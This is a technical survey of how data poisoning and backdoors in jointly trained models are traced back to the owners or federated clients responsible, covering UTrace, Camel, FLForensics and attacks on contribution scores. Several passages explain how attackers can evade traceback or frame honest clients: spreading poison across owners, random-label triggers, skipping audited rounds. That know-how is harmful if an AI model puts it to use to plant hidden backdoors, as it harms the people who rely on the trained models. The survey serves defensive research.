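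In a test with 100 writers, Chaudhari and colleagues found that SafeNet, which uses one model per owner, kept a higher certified accuracy under heavy poisoning than random groups of two or four, even though grouping is the natural remedy for owners with little data. They limited both methods to 100 models so that prediction times would be similar. Cao, Jia and Gong had found that the certified accuracy of random groups rises considerably between 100 and 500 models, because the statistical estimate improves. The result therefore favours one model per owner when prediction time is limited, but doesn't settle which method is better without that limit.

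Rose and colleagues, who include two of SafeNet's three designers, accept that neither input checks nor ensembles can prevent every poisoning attack. They propose tracing harmful predictions back to owners as a further defence.

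## Tracing poison to owners in private training, 2022 to 2025

A check before training has to work without knowing which mistake the attacker wants the model to make, but a harmful prediction reveals it. If the hospitals' joint model calls an obviously diseased scan healthy, the defender can use that scan and its wrong label to search for the training data that taught the model to connect them. Researchers call this search *traceback*. It comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can identify owners whose poison got past the input checks. An ensemble such as SafeNet outvotes those owners without identifying them.

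### From samples to owners

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, traced wrong predictions to individual training samples. Their method begins with the whole training set under suspicion and clears it group by group:

1. It groups the suspected samples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. It *unlearns* one group, which means adjusting the finished model to undo that group's influence without training again from the beginning.
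3. If the wrong prediction is unaffected, the group is innocent and the method removes it from the suspects.
4. It regroups the remaining samples and continues until it can't clear any more.

Shan and colleagues tested this on image and malware classifiers, with three attacks that used false labels and three that left the labels correct. More than 98.4% of the samples they blamed were poisoned, and they found more than 96.8% of the poisoned samples. The method also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

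This procedure does not depend on who supplied each sample, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing the same samples among more owners. However, it is a poor fit for private joint training. The servers must not learn which samples they have cleared, because that would leak information about the data, so each round has to process the entire training set on secret shares. Scores for individual samples could also help someone work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. For these reasons, and because contracts and courts deal with organisations, private traceback looks for owners rather than individual samples.

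Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, developed audits for secure multi-party computation that trace a wrong prediction to a data owner. Lycklama presented the system that same year under the name *Camel* (Collaborative Audits for Machine Learning). The servers prepare one altered model for each owner by unlearning that owner's whole dataset. When someone reports a wrong prediction, the servers run the input through every altered model. If removing one owner's data corrects the prediction, that owner is the suspect. Rose and colleagues found that this works well for a single malicious owner but less well when the attacker has spread the poison across several owners.

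### When removing one owner changes nothing

Suppose two hospitals each hold 250 scans that carry a trigger and the false label "healthy". A defender with unlimited computing power retrains the model from scratch without the first hospital's data. The second hospital's 250 scans remain, so the new model learns the same backdoor. The same thing happens when the defender leaves out only the second hospital's data, so both hospitals pass the test, as an honest one would.

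Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this in an appendix. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the distributions of clean and poisoned examples, and let $\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mu) \ge 0$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on examples from $\mu$. Let $\Theta_c$ contain the models with the lowest possible loss on clean data, and $\Theta_p$ those with the lowest possible loss on poisoned data. If at least one model belongs to both sets, then for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

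$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\ \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\mu_p\big) = \Theta_c \cap \Theta_p .$$

The proof is short. Let $L_c$ and $L_p$ be the two lowest losses. The loss on the mixture is a weighted average, so

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mu_c) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mu_p) \ \ge\ \alpha L_c + (1-\alpha) L_p .$$

A model in both sets reaches this lower bound. Any other model exceeds the minimum in at least one of the two terms, and since both terms have positive weight, its total is above the bound. The best models for the mixture are therefore exactly those in both sets.

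The right-hand side of the theorem does not contain $\alpha$, so the amount of poison makes no difference as long as there is some. Suppose $k$ of $m$ owners hold the same poisoned dataset and the others hold the same clean one, all of equal size. The clean share is $(m-k)/m$, and removing one poisoned owner raises it to $(m-k)/(m-1)$. With two poisoned owners in ten, it rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, and the set of best models stays the same. The clean share reaches 1 only when $k = 1$, and models without the backdoor are then among the best again.

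Backdoors readily meet the condition that one model can fit both the honest and the poisoned data. If honest scans never carry the trigger, a flexible enough model can learn to give the false label only when the trigger is present. The condition fails when the poison contradicts the honest data. If the same scan is labeled diseased in one hospital's dataset and healthy in another's, no model can fit both labels. The best fit then depends on how many copies carry each label, so removing one owner's data changes the model.

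The theorem also assumes that training finds a best possible model, which means that even one poisoned scan would be enough to teach the backdoor. In practice, a backdoor needs a certain number of samples. Say it needs 250. If two hospitals hold 125 each, removing either one may break the backdoor and expose both. An attacker who wants to survive the removal of any one owner must make sure that the other $k-1$ still hold 250 between them, which takes a total of

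$$250 \cdot \frac{k}{k-1}$$

poisoned scans. For two hospitals that is 500, twice the minimum, but for ten it is only 278. The extra poison is cheap once the attacker controls many owners.

A defender could remove owners in pairs or larger groups instead. Ten owners make 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, and the defender would need a separate model for each one.

### Why approximate unlearning resists spreading better

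Camel approximates unlearning by training the existing model a little further instead of retraining from scratch. Rose and colleagues show that this approximation works better than exact retraining would when several owners' data is poisoned.

Their analysis treats approximate unlearning as relabelling. The owner's inputs stay in the training data, but their labels are replaced by an even spread over all $C$ classes. The analysis also leaves out the learning process itself and assumes that the model's probabilities match the proportions of labels in the data. Take an input that carries a trigger found in no clean data, and let $p$ be the probability of the attacker's target label before unlearning. Let $\alpha$ again be the clean share of the data and $\beta$ the share of the owner to be unlearned. If that owner is poisoned, the probability becomes

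$$p' = p + \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{C} - p\right).$$

If the owner is honest, the probability stays at $p$.

With $k$ poisoned owners of equal size, the fraction $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ is $1/k$. For a fully learned backdoor, $p = 1$. The table gives the results for ten classes, along with the usual loss, $-\ln p'$, which starts at zero.

| Poisoned owners | Target's probability after exact retraining without one | After approximate unlearning of one | Loss after approximate unlearning |
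|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No backdoor left | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The middle columns differ because exact retraining deletes the owner's triggered scans, and all the remaining triggered scans have the target label. Approximate unlearning keeps the owner's scans but spreads their labels over ten classes, so training on them counteracts the backdoor. With two poisoned owners, half of the triggered scans have the target label, as do a tenth of the other half, for a total share of $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$.

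At 0.55 the model still gives the wrong answer, because each of the other nine labels has a probability of only 0.05. A test that checks whether the prediction has been corrected would not flag either owner. The loss is far more sensitive: if the model originally gave the target a probability of 0.999, its loss was 0.001, and even a drop to 0.775 makes it about 250 times larger. Rose and colleagues therefore score owners by the loss when they test unlearning. The drop in probability is still proportional to $1/k$, so spreading the poison helps the attacker, but more slowly than it would against exact retraining.

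### How UTrace scores an owner

Rose and colleagues' UTrace system measures which training samples pushed the model towards the wrong answer during training, without removing anyone's data.

The *gradient* $\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$ of a sample $z$ is the direction in which changing the parameters $\theta$ increases the loss on $z$ fastest. A training step on $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way. If the step has learning rate $\eta$, the loss on some other example $\hat z$ changes by approximately

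$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta;z),\ \nabla\ell(\theta;\hat z)\big\rangle ,$$

so when the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $z$ also teaches the model $\hat z$. For traceback, $\hat z$ is the reported input together with the *wrong* label. Rose and colleagues assume that honest samples do not align with it strongly enough to cause the attack, and that poisoned samples must.

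The full procedure is as follows.

1. At regular checkpoints during training, the servers save the model $\theta_t$, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and a compressed gradient for every training sample.
2. When a client reports a wrong prediction, they compute its gradient at each checkpoint.
3. They score each training sample by its cosine similarity to the reported prediction, added up over the set $T$ of checkpoints:

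$$I(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t \in T} \eta_t\, \frac{\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\, \nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\rVert}.$$

4. Each owner's *responsibility score* is the mean of the $h$ highest scores among that owner's samples.
5. The servers rank the owners by this score and accuse those above a threshold.

Dividing by the lengths in step 3 matters because a sample that the model already fits has a very short gradient. A backdoor is often easy to learn, so without this correction the poisoned samples could look unimportant for much of training.

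Step 4 deals with owners whose data is mostly clean. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 5,000 scans are poisoned and score 0.8, while the others score 0 on average. The mean over the whole dataset is 0.008, which is hard to tell from zero, but the mean of the 32 highest scores is 0.8. Reducing the share of poisoned samples therefore does little to hide an owner until very few remain in its dataset.

Rose and colleagues set the threshold by training models on clean data and tracing the models' ordinary mistakes. They chose a value at which they would wrongly accuse an owner in 0.1% of those cases. The comparison between owners also requires fewer than half of them to be malicious.

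### Why duplicates elsewhere don't matter

At fixed parameters $\theta_t$, the score of a sample depends only on that sample and the reported prediction. If two hospitals hold the same poisoned scan, both copies get the same score, and neither score depends on the other copy being present. When samples are instead judged by the effect of removing them, the second copy hides the first because it keeps the backdoor working.

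The statement assumes fixed parameters because copies affect how the parameters develop during training. This matters little when an attacker divides a given set of poisoned samples among several owners, because the split changes only which owner holds each sample. The pooled training set stays the same, and so do the checkpoints and each sample's score, apart from random variation between training runs.

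### Storing gradients and computing on shares

Traceback may happen long after training, when owners have left or have had to delete their data for legal reasons. The servers therefore need stored gradients, but storing full gradients would take up far too much space. The image classifier in the experiments is ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million parameters. With 50,000 training images and 50 checkpoints, the complete record would contain about 28 trillion numbers.

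UTrace keeps only the gradient for the last layer or two of the network, which is also much cheaper to compute. It then multiplies this gradient by a random matrix $G$ that reduces it to $r$ numbers. The entries of $G$ are independent draws from a bell curve with variance $1/r$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\big] = u^{\top}v$$

for any two gradients $u$ and $v$. The short versions thus have the right inner product on average. With $r = 64$, as in the main image tests, the record shrinks to 160 million numbers. The price is noise: two gradients at right angles, whose true cosine is 0, will typically appear to have a cosine of about 0.12 in one direction or the other. UTrace draws a new matrix at each checkpoint so that a single bad draw doesn't distort the whole trace.

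The servers hold these records as secret shares and score them in that form. Divisions and square roots are slow on secret shares, so a faster variant first picks 512 samples per owner by the plain inner product and calculates cosines only for those. It hides which samples it picks by sorting all of them together with the numbers needed for the next step. This variant failed to find the relevant poisoned samples in text data, so the researchers calculated every cosine there.

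### Ten owners, up to four compromised

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with approximate unlearning, the technique behind Camel. All the figures below come from the 2024 version of their paper, in which UTrace uses gradients alone. They divided each dataset among ten owners and compromised one to four of them. They distributed a fixed number of poisoned samples at random among the compromised owners, so each held fewer poisoned samples when more owners were compromised.

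Of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, *BadNets* adds a trigger to 2,500 images and changes their labels. The *subpopulation* attack mislabels 1,000 similar images, without a trigger, so that the model misclassifies others like them. *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent* are *clean-label* attacks, which make small changes to 500 images but leave the labels correct. Witches' Brew tries to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph, and Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor. The table gives the share of compromised owners that each method accused.

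| Attack | Unlearning, 1 owner | Unlearning, 2 owners | Unlearning, 4 owners | UTrace, 1 owner | UTrace, 2 owners | UTrace, 4 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 92.1% | 54.8% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 63.5% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 8.3% | 0% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 47.2% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 26.1% | 0.2% |

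Spreading the poison hurt both methods in almost every case. The difference between them was clearest on the subpopulation attack, where unlearning did better with one compromised owner but was nearly useless with four, while UTrace still caught about a quarter. UTrace declined much less, but its detection rate was probably still low enough to satisfy an attacker who controls four of ten owners.

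Unlearning had a perfect detection record on BadNets, but with one compromised owner, it also wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest owners, about 25 times the intended rate. With nine honest owners, that is one wrongly flagged owner in every four or five traces. UTrace wrongly flagged 0.02% of honest owners.

Rose and colleagues conclude that in most cases UTrace beats unlearning on every attack except Sleeper Agent. Their results support this mainly when more owners are compromised. Unlearning did better on the subpopulation attack when only one owner was compromised, and on Sleeper Agent regardless of the number. The abstract of a later version describes UTrace as a combination of gradient similarity and unlearning, which seems sensible because each method catches attacks that the other misses, but the abstract gives no figures. The combination would have to improve considerably on both methods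 to help with Witches' Brew, where neither method identified any compromised owner once four owners were involved.

The other datasets show a similar decline. On short film reviews with four compromised owners, unlearning caught between 0% and 4.7% of them across four text backdoors, while UTrace caught between 33.6% and 85.2%. On malware, the outcome depended on how the attacker chose the trigger. With randomly chosen program features, UTrace caught 32.8% when there was one compromised owner and 1.6% when there were four. With features the model relied on heavily, UTrace caught 98.4% even with four, compared with 5.9% for unlearning. This second attack also left all labels correct, so clean labels alone do not make poison untraceable.

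### Good rankings, missed thresholds

The methods ranked owners better than their falling detection rates suggest. Rose and colleagues scored each method's ranking on a scale where 1 means that every compromised owner came above every honest one. On the film reviews, unlearning scored 1 for all four backdoors and any number of compromised owners, even when it flagged none of them. On the subpopulation attack with four compromised owners, it detected only 1.6% of them but had a ranking score of 0.976.

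The formula explains much of this for unlearning. With four compromised owners, removing one raises the loss by 0.25 instead of 2.30. That may still be more than removing any honest owner would raise it in the same case. But the threshold comes from ordinary mistakes, which are often borderline, and removing an honest owner can change the loss on a borderline input considerably.

UTrace has a milder version of the same problem. Each poisoned sample keeps its score when the attacker divides the poison, but the owner's score can fall because it is the average of that owner's top 32 sample scores. Those 32 come from 1,000 poisoned images when one owner holds them all, but from only about 250 when four owners share them. If the poisoned images' scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top 32 drops from about 2.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. In the unlearning formula, the same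 division cuts the effect on the probability to a quarter.

In the Witches' Brew tests with four compromised owners, UTrace always ranked a guilty owner first, but none of the guilty owners reached the threshold. Without the threshold, the ranking is useful evidence only if the auditor already knows that an attack took place, for example because the input has a visible trigger. UTrace produces a ranking for every mistake, including the ordinary mistakes that any model makes, so an auditor who always investigated the top-ranked owner would regularly investigate an innocent one.

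The number of samples in the average, $h$, also affects detection. On BadNets with four compromised owners, raising $h$ from 32 to 64 reduced detection from nearly 100% to under 40%. Rose and colleagues explain that honest samples begin to dominate the average when $h$ is too large. But each compromised owner held about 625 poisoned images, far more than the 64 being averaged, so many of these images probably scored no higher than honest ones. On the subpopulation attack, detection was best at 256, so an auditor who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best value in advance.

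### Attacks designed against unlearning

Rose and colleagues also built two attacks to exploit weaknesses in approximate unlearning. The first is based on the unlearning formula, in which the probability of the target label barely changes if $p$ is already close to $1/C$. The attacker therefore adds many random labels to the triggered samples. If the target ends up with a probability of 0.15 and each of the other nine labels with about 0.094, the model still gives the wrong answer because the target is the most likely label. Unlearning the only poisoned owner then lowers the target's probability from 0.15 to 0.10, which raises the loss by 0.41, compared with 2.30 for a fully learned backdoor.

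The second attack makes honest owners look guilty. Its trigger makes the model mislabel each class as a particular other class, so cars are labelled as ships, ships as cats, and so on. The model has to recognise the true class before it can give the intended wrong answer. Unlearning an honest owner's data damages that ability, which disrupts the attack and makes that owner appear responsible for it.

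| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Unlearning, 1 owner | Unlearning, 4 owners | UTrace, 1 owner | UTrace, 4 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 22.1% | 0% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| Permuted classes | 78.9% | 18.7% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Both | 0.6% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |

With both tricks and a single compromised owner, unlearning had a ranking score of 0.315. Ranking ten owners at random would score 0.293 on average, so the method did barely better than chance even though the attacker hadn't divided the poison among several owners.

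These tests show how fragile approximate unlearning is, but they provide less evidence about UTrace, because the researchers designed the attacks against the other method and did not tailor any as carefully to UTrace.

### Twenty owners

Doubling the number of owners gave mixed results.

| Compromised owners out of 20 | BadNets, unlearning | BadNets, UTrace | Subpopulation, unlearning | Subpopulation, UTrace |
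|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 89.2% | 40.3% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.5% | 8.3% | 89.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 43.2% | 0% | 60.2% |

With eight compromised owners in twenty instead of four in ten, UTrace's detection rate for the subpopulation attack rose from 24.0% to 60.2%. Its rate for BadNets fell from 95.5% to 43.2%, although the ranking score stayed at about 0.97. The share of compromised owners and the percentage of poison each held were the same in both cases. These results don't show how UTrace would perform with hundreds of owners.

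In all these tests, the owners had almost the same mixture of classes. Real owners often don't, which may make false accusations more likely. For example, if only one hospital treats children, an ordinary mistake on a child's scan is likely to align best with that hospital's data. A threshold the defender set using owners with similar class mixtures would not account for this.

### What a trace costs

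Both systems do most of their computation before anyone reports a wrong prediction. Camel prepares an altered model for each owner, while UTrace calculates gradients at each checkpoint. The table gives times for CIFAR-10 with ten owners. The weaker form of security assumes that the servers follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it. The stronger form also covers servers that deviate from the protocol.

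| Step | Camel | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, weaker security, local network | 696 hours | 374 hours |
| Preparation, stronger security, local network | 2,734 hours | 1,372 hours |
| One trace, stronger security, local network | 27 seconds | 187–217 seconds |
| One trace, stronger security, long-distance network | 73 minutes | 370–374 minutes |

Camel is faster at the trace itself because it runs the input through ten models, while UTrace goes through 50 checkpoints. For comparison, a single private prediction takes 2.25 seconds on the local network with stronger security. A six-hour trace over a long-distance network is not a major problem if traces are rare.

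Preparation is the larger burden, taking 57 days for UTrace and 114 for Camel with the stronger security. Camel's preparation time grows with the number of owners because each needs a separate model, while the number of gradients UTrace needs depends on the samples and checkpoints. Unlearning all 45 pairs of owners, which would help against an attacker who controls two, would take about 12,300 hours (17 months) at Camel's time per model. Unlearning every group of four to counter an attacker who controls four owners would take more than six years.

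### Where the gradients may mislead

UTrace depends on having checkpoints from when the model learns the attack. Rose and colleagues space them evenly over training and acknowledge that this may not be best if the model learns the backdoor very early or very late. The weights in the formula make late learning the greater problem. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the learning rate fell to a tenth after ten of the thirty passes over the data, and twice more after that. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the first ten passes therefore account for about 90% of the total weight in a sample's score.

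The assumption that poisoned samples align with the reported prediction held for all ten attacks in the paper, although weakly for some. Rose and colleagues suspect that an attacker could break this assumption by changing how the network's earlier layers represent images, so that the poison contributes to the wrong answer only indirectly. They did not build such an attack, but UTrace would probably record little evidence of one because it stores gradients for only the last layers.

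UTrace also relies on clients to report wrong predictions honestly. A malicious client could invent one to incriminate a particular hospital, and Rose and colleagues leave this problem to existing cryptographic methods that could be added to the system. UTrace also needs a gradient for each training sample, which the server in federated learning never receives. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate method for that setting.

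## Tracing clients in federated learning and misleading the trace, 2025 to 2026

*FLForensics*, a method by Jia and colleagues, traces a wrong prediction to clients using only the models and updates a federated server already handles.

### How FLForensics finds suspects

1. During training, the server saves the shared model $w_t$ and the update $\Delta_{i,t}$ of every participating client $i$, by default in every tenth round. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and 150 saved rounds, this took about 15 gigabytes.
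2. When someone reports a misclassified input, the server pairs it with the wrong label. This pair is $\hat z$. Each client gets the score

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \big\langle \nabla\ell(w_t;\hat z),\ \Delta_{i,t}\big\rangle ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

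3. The server computes a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way for a different pair $z'$, which consists of random noise and the same wrong label.
4. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar pairs of scores.
5. Groups with a positive average $s_i$ are suspects. The server divides each suspect group's total $s'$ by its total $s$, and accuses the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined. Clients that fit no group go through the same ratio test individually.

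The second score protects honest clients with unusual data. Suppose the model labels a diseased scan "healthy". A hospital with mostly healthy patients pushes the model towards "healthy" for almost any input, so its first score is high even though it has poisoned nothing. Its second score is also high, because its updates favour "healthy" even for noise. A poisoned update favours "healthy" mainly for inputs like the reported one, so its second score is lower.

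For example, suppose 20 malicious clients each have scores of 0.8 and 0.1, 10 honest clients with many healthy scans each have scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and everyone else has a negative first score. The malicious group's ratio is 0.125 and the honest group's is 1.5. The two groups combined have a ratio of $(20 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.6)/(20 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.4) = 0.4$, so the server accuses only the malicious group.

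The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one suspect group always has a ratio at or below it. If the attack had failed and only the ten honest clients had positive first scores, the combined ratio would equal theirs, and the server would accuse them.

Dividing the poison also weakens the first score. If a client takes one gradient step on all its data, its update is an average over its samples, and its score is proportional to their average alignment with the reported mistake. When an attacker divides the same poisoned samples among ten clients instead of giving them all to one, the poison therefore adds roughly a tenth as much to each client's score. UTrace avoids averaging over the whole dataset by using only an owner's highest-scoring samples.

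### What the theory guarantees

Jia and colleagues prove that the scores separate malicious from honest clients if several conditions hold. In every saved round, a malicious client's update, applied alone, must leave the loss on $\hat z$ no higher than an honest client's update would, and the loss on $z'$ no lower. All clients must take part in those rounds, the loss must change linearly near the current model, and $z'$ must be a genuine example of its label instead of noise.

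Linearity turns the first comparison of losses into

$$\big\langle \nabla\ell(w_t;\hat z),\, \Delta_{\text{mal},t}\big\rangle \ \le\ \big\langle \nabla\ell(w_t;\hat z),\, \Delta_{\text{hon},t}\big\rangle .$$

Multiplying by $-\alpha_t$ and summing over the rounds gives $s_{\text{mal}} \ge s_{\text{hon}}$. The same steps for $z'$ give $s'_{\text{mal}} \le s'_{\text{hon}}$, so the gap $s' - s$ is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. Honest clients with more examples of the wrong label also have high first scores, which is explained by the further assumption that these clients favour the wrong answer more.

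The result follows almost directly from the definition of an attack. It allows the scores to be equal, so it doesn't guarantee that the clustering will separate malicious clients from honest ones, and it puts no limit on false accusations. The published corollary about ratios also fails when both second scores are negative. Scores of 10 and −1 for a malicious client and 1 and −0.9 for an honest one satisfy the inequalities, but the ratios are −0.1 and −0.9, which makes the honest client look guiltier.

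### How well the trace worked

The experiments covered three attacks on four image datasets and one set of tweets, usually with 20 malicious clients among 100. FLForensics flagged no honest clients in 12 of the 15 combinations and found every malicious client in 13. The highest false-positive rate was 3.8%, or three of 80 honest clients. A version without the second score usually flagged 10% to 12.5% of honest clients.

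Adding more attackers did little to hide them. On CIFAR-10, the method found every malicious client when they made up 10% or 20% of the total, missed one of 30 at 30%, and missed two of 40 at 40%. It never accused an honest client. But each added client had a full set of poisoned samples, whereas Rose and colleagues kept the total amount of poison fixed as they added compromised owners, which is a harder test for a trace. None of the three attacks split a trigger across clients.

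Jia and colleagues varied how evenly the data was distributed by sending a chosen share of each class to one tenth of the clients. The trace made no errors when that share was 10% (an even distribution), 30% or 50%. At 70%, it missed three of the 20 malicious clients but accused no honest ones. The researchers did not report results for more uneven distributions.

The trace also worked when the server used a trimmed mean or a median. On CIFAR-10, these rules raised one backdoor's success rate from 68% under plain averaging to 95% and 93%, so a later check was useful there.

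The researchers then let attackers adapt by poisoning less often or changing the trigger. The table gives the results for 20 malicious and 80 honest clients.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Poison in each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Poison in each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
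| Poison in every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| Trigger in random positions | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Very small trigger | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the trace only by making the attack ineffective. The table mostly supports this, although a backdoor that works one time in five may be enough for an attacker who can try several inputs. In the last row, where the attack fails, the server accused no malicious clients and ten honest ones, probably those with the most examples of the target label.

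The experiments don't include an attacker who behaves honestly only in the rounds that the server saves. If the server saves every tenth round, such an attacker could still poison the other nine. The server could counter this by choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping them secret.

### Inflating a contribution score

Operators use a trace to find which clients are to blame for one prediction. They also use *contribution scores* to divide credit for the whole model, as a hospital consortium might do to share out payments. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one client could raise its score without harming the model.

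Their main evaluator was a federated version of the *Shapley value*, which is the average improvement a client makes across all the orders in which clients could join. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% without any clients, 70% with A alone, 80% with B alone and 90% with both. A adds 20 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its value is 15. By the same calculation, B's value is 25. The second evaluator, *leave-one-out*, measures only the drop in performance when a client is removed from the full group, which is 10 points for A and 20 for B.

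The tests used ten clients with different mixtures of classes. The attacker was the client that scored lowest in an honest run. It mixed a small amount of artificial data into its training and adjusted that data so that its update would look ordinary and useful. Under the threat model, the attacker saw only the shared models, but the published procedure also refers to a reference set of honest updates.

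| Dataset and network | Attacker's rank, before and after | Attacker's share of credit, before and after | Model accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 → 2 | 5.5% → 16.8% | 76.8% → 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 10 → 6 | 0.0% → 7.6% | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 10 → 4 | 0.0% → 11.6% | 71.6% → 69.7% |
| Fashion, ResNet-18 | 10 → 6 | 0.0% → 7.4% | 73.1% → 72.2% |
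| Fashion, WRN-28-10 | 10 → 7 | 0.0% → 8.9% | 64.5% → 60.1% |
| Fashion, VGG16 | 10 → 5 | 0.0% → 10.7% | 73.2% → 69.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 10 → 6 | 0.0% → 9.3% | 84.1% → 81.2% |
| House numbers, WRN-28-10 | 10 → 7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | 75.7% → 77.7% |
| House numbers, VGG16 | 10 → 6 | 0.0% → 12.6% | 83.5% → 81.1% |

The attacker's score rose in all nine cases. Gao and colleagues write that it reached the upper half of the ranking, but it did so in only three. The 5.5% in the first row is odd, because their normalisation should give the lowest client a score of zero. Leave-one-out produced a similar shift in the one configuration they report for it. Clients that already ranked high gained little.

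The claim that the model is unharmed is less well supported. Accuracy fell in six of the nine settings, by up to 4.4 points, and rose in three, by up to 7.1. The tables don't show how much accuracy varied between repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Where accuracy rose, the attacker may have contributed more than before.

A standard filter that removes outlying updates had precision and recall between 0% and 2%, while picking one client at random each round would have achieved 10%. The attacker's updates therefore looked more typical than those of many honest clients. An earlier attack, *ACE* (2024), also raised malicious clients' scores under five evaluation methods and despite six countermeasures.

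### From credit to blame

Gao and colleagues warn that manipulated contribution scores could lead an operator to misidentify harmful clients, but they tested only inflated scores. They didn't trace a harmful prediction or try to make an honest client look guilty. A contribution score measures a client's effect on overall accuracy, whereas FLForensics measures its effect on one mistake, so an attack that works against one may not work against the other. However, both depend on updates that the client chooses. An operator who excluded clients based on their contribution scores could also keep a poisoner that had inflated its own.

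*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing wrongful accusation. In its experiments, one of five clients tried to lower a chosen rival's contribution score. The rival's score changed significantly in every test where clients held different data. When their data was similar, the attack had little reliable effect on the simpler of the two tasks, because an update that hurts one client then tends to hurt all of them.

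This attacker was unusually powerful, since it saw every honest update before sending its own and knew part of the server's test set. It also lost more of its own score than the rival did, and repeating the attack damaged the model so badly that ordinary monitoring would reveal it. The experiment shows that one client can make another look less useful, but a low score does not establish that the rival caused a particular wrong prediction.

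Scores can be poor evidence of guilt even when no one tries to manipulate them. Pejo and colleagues had one client train on false labels and found that a Shapley-type score barely distinguished it from honest clients, while a score based on the direction of updates ranked it last every time. But when they gave each successive client more random labels than the one before and combined updates with Krum, the direction-based score rated the client with completely random labels above the one with clean data.

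### What an accusation needs

Across the 15 main tests of FLForensics, the server wrongly accused six of 1,056 honest clients, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a system with 80 honest clients would produce about one false accusation in every two traces. Each test traced only one input. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent judgements of honest clients without an error. Even at a rate of 0.1%, weekly traces of twenty honest hospitals would wrongly accuse about one hospital a year.

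The operator of FLForensics can't set a threshold to achieve a chosen rate, because the cut-off comes from the suspects. The published rule for clients outside any group also omits a check that the first score is positive. A client with scores of −0.2 and 0.3 has a ratio of −1.5 and could be accused, even though its updates pushed against the wrong answer. *FedUP* (2025), a method for removing malicious clients' influence from a model, accounts for the possibility that a client is wrongly flagged and excluded.

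The report that starts the trace also needs checking. Jia and colleagues adapted their method to recognise ordinary mistakes by looking for suspect groups whose two scores are similar. The adapted method correctly identified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 reported mistakes came from an attack, it would flag about ten of those and about 20 of the other 990 as attacks. Two thirds of the flagged reports would then be false alarms.

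They left deliberately crafted reports to future work. The operator can rerun the saved model to confirm that it gave the reported answer, and can ask an independent expert for the correct one. Neither step rules out the possibility that someone altered the input to make an unpoisoned model fail.

The records must also be reliable. FLForensics assumes an honest server, but a dishonest one could replace a stored update and frame its sender. If each client signed its updates, together with the round number and the model it had received, an auditor could later detect the substitution. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes signed evidence of which clients a round included. This helps show that a client took part, but not how its data affected the model. Keeping the updates also creates a risk, because anyone who breaks into the server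 after training can read them.

Retraining without the accused clients is a useful further check. In one of the weaker CIFAR-10 traces, which found 18 of 20 malicious clients, this reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. However, the check tests the accused as a group, so it would not distinguish an honest client from the 18 malicious ones accused with it.

Jia and colleagues count genuine clients that an attacker has broken into as malicious. The trace can therefore identify a hospital's updates without showing whether the hospital or an intruder poisoned them, which matters for liability.

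### When secure aggregation hides the updates

FLForensics can't score individual clients under secure aggregation, because the server has no access to each client's update $\Delta_{i,t}$. *TraceFL* (2023), which traces a prediction through the neurons that produced it, also needs each client's separate contribution to those neurons.

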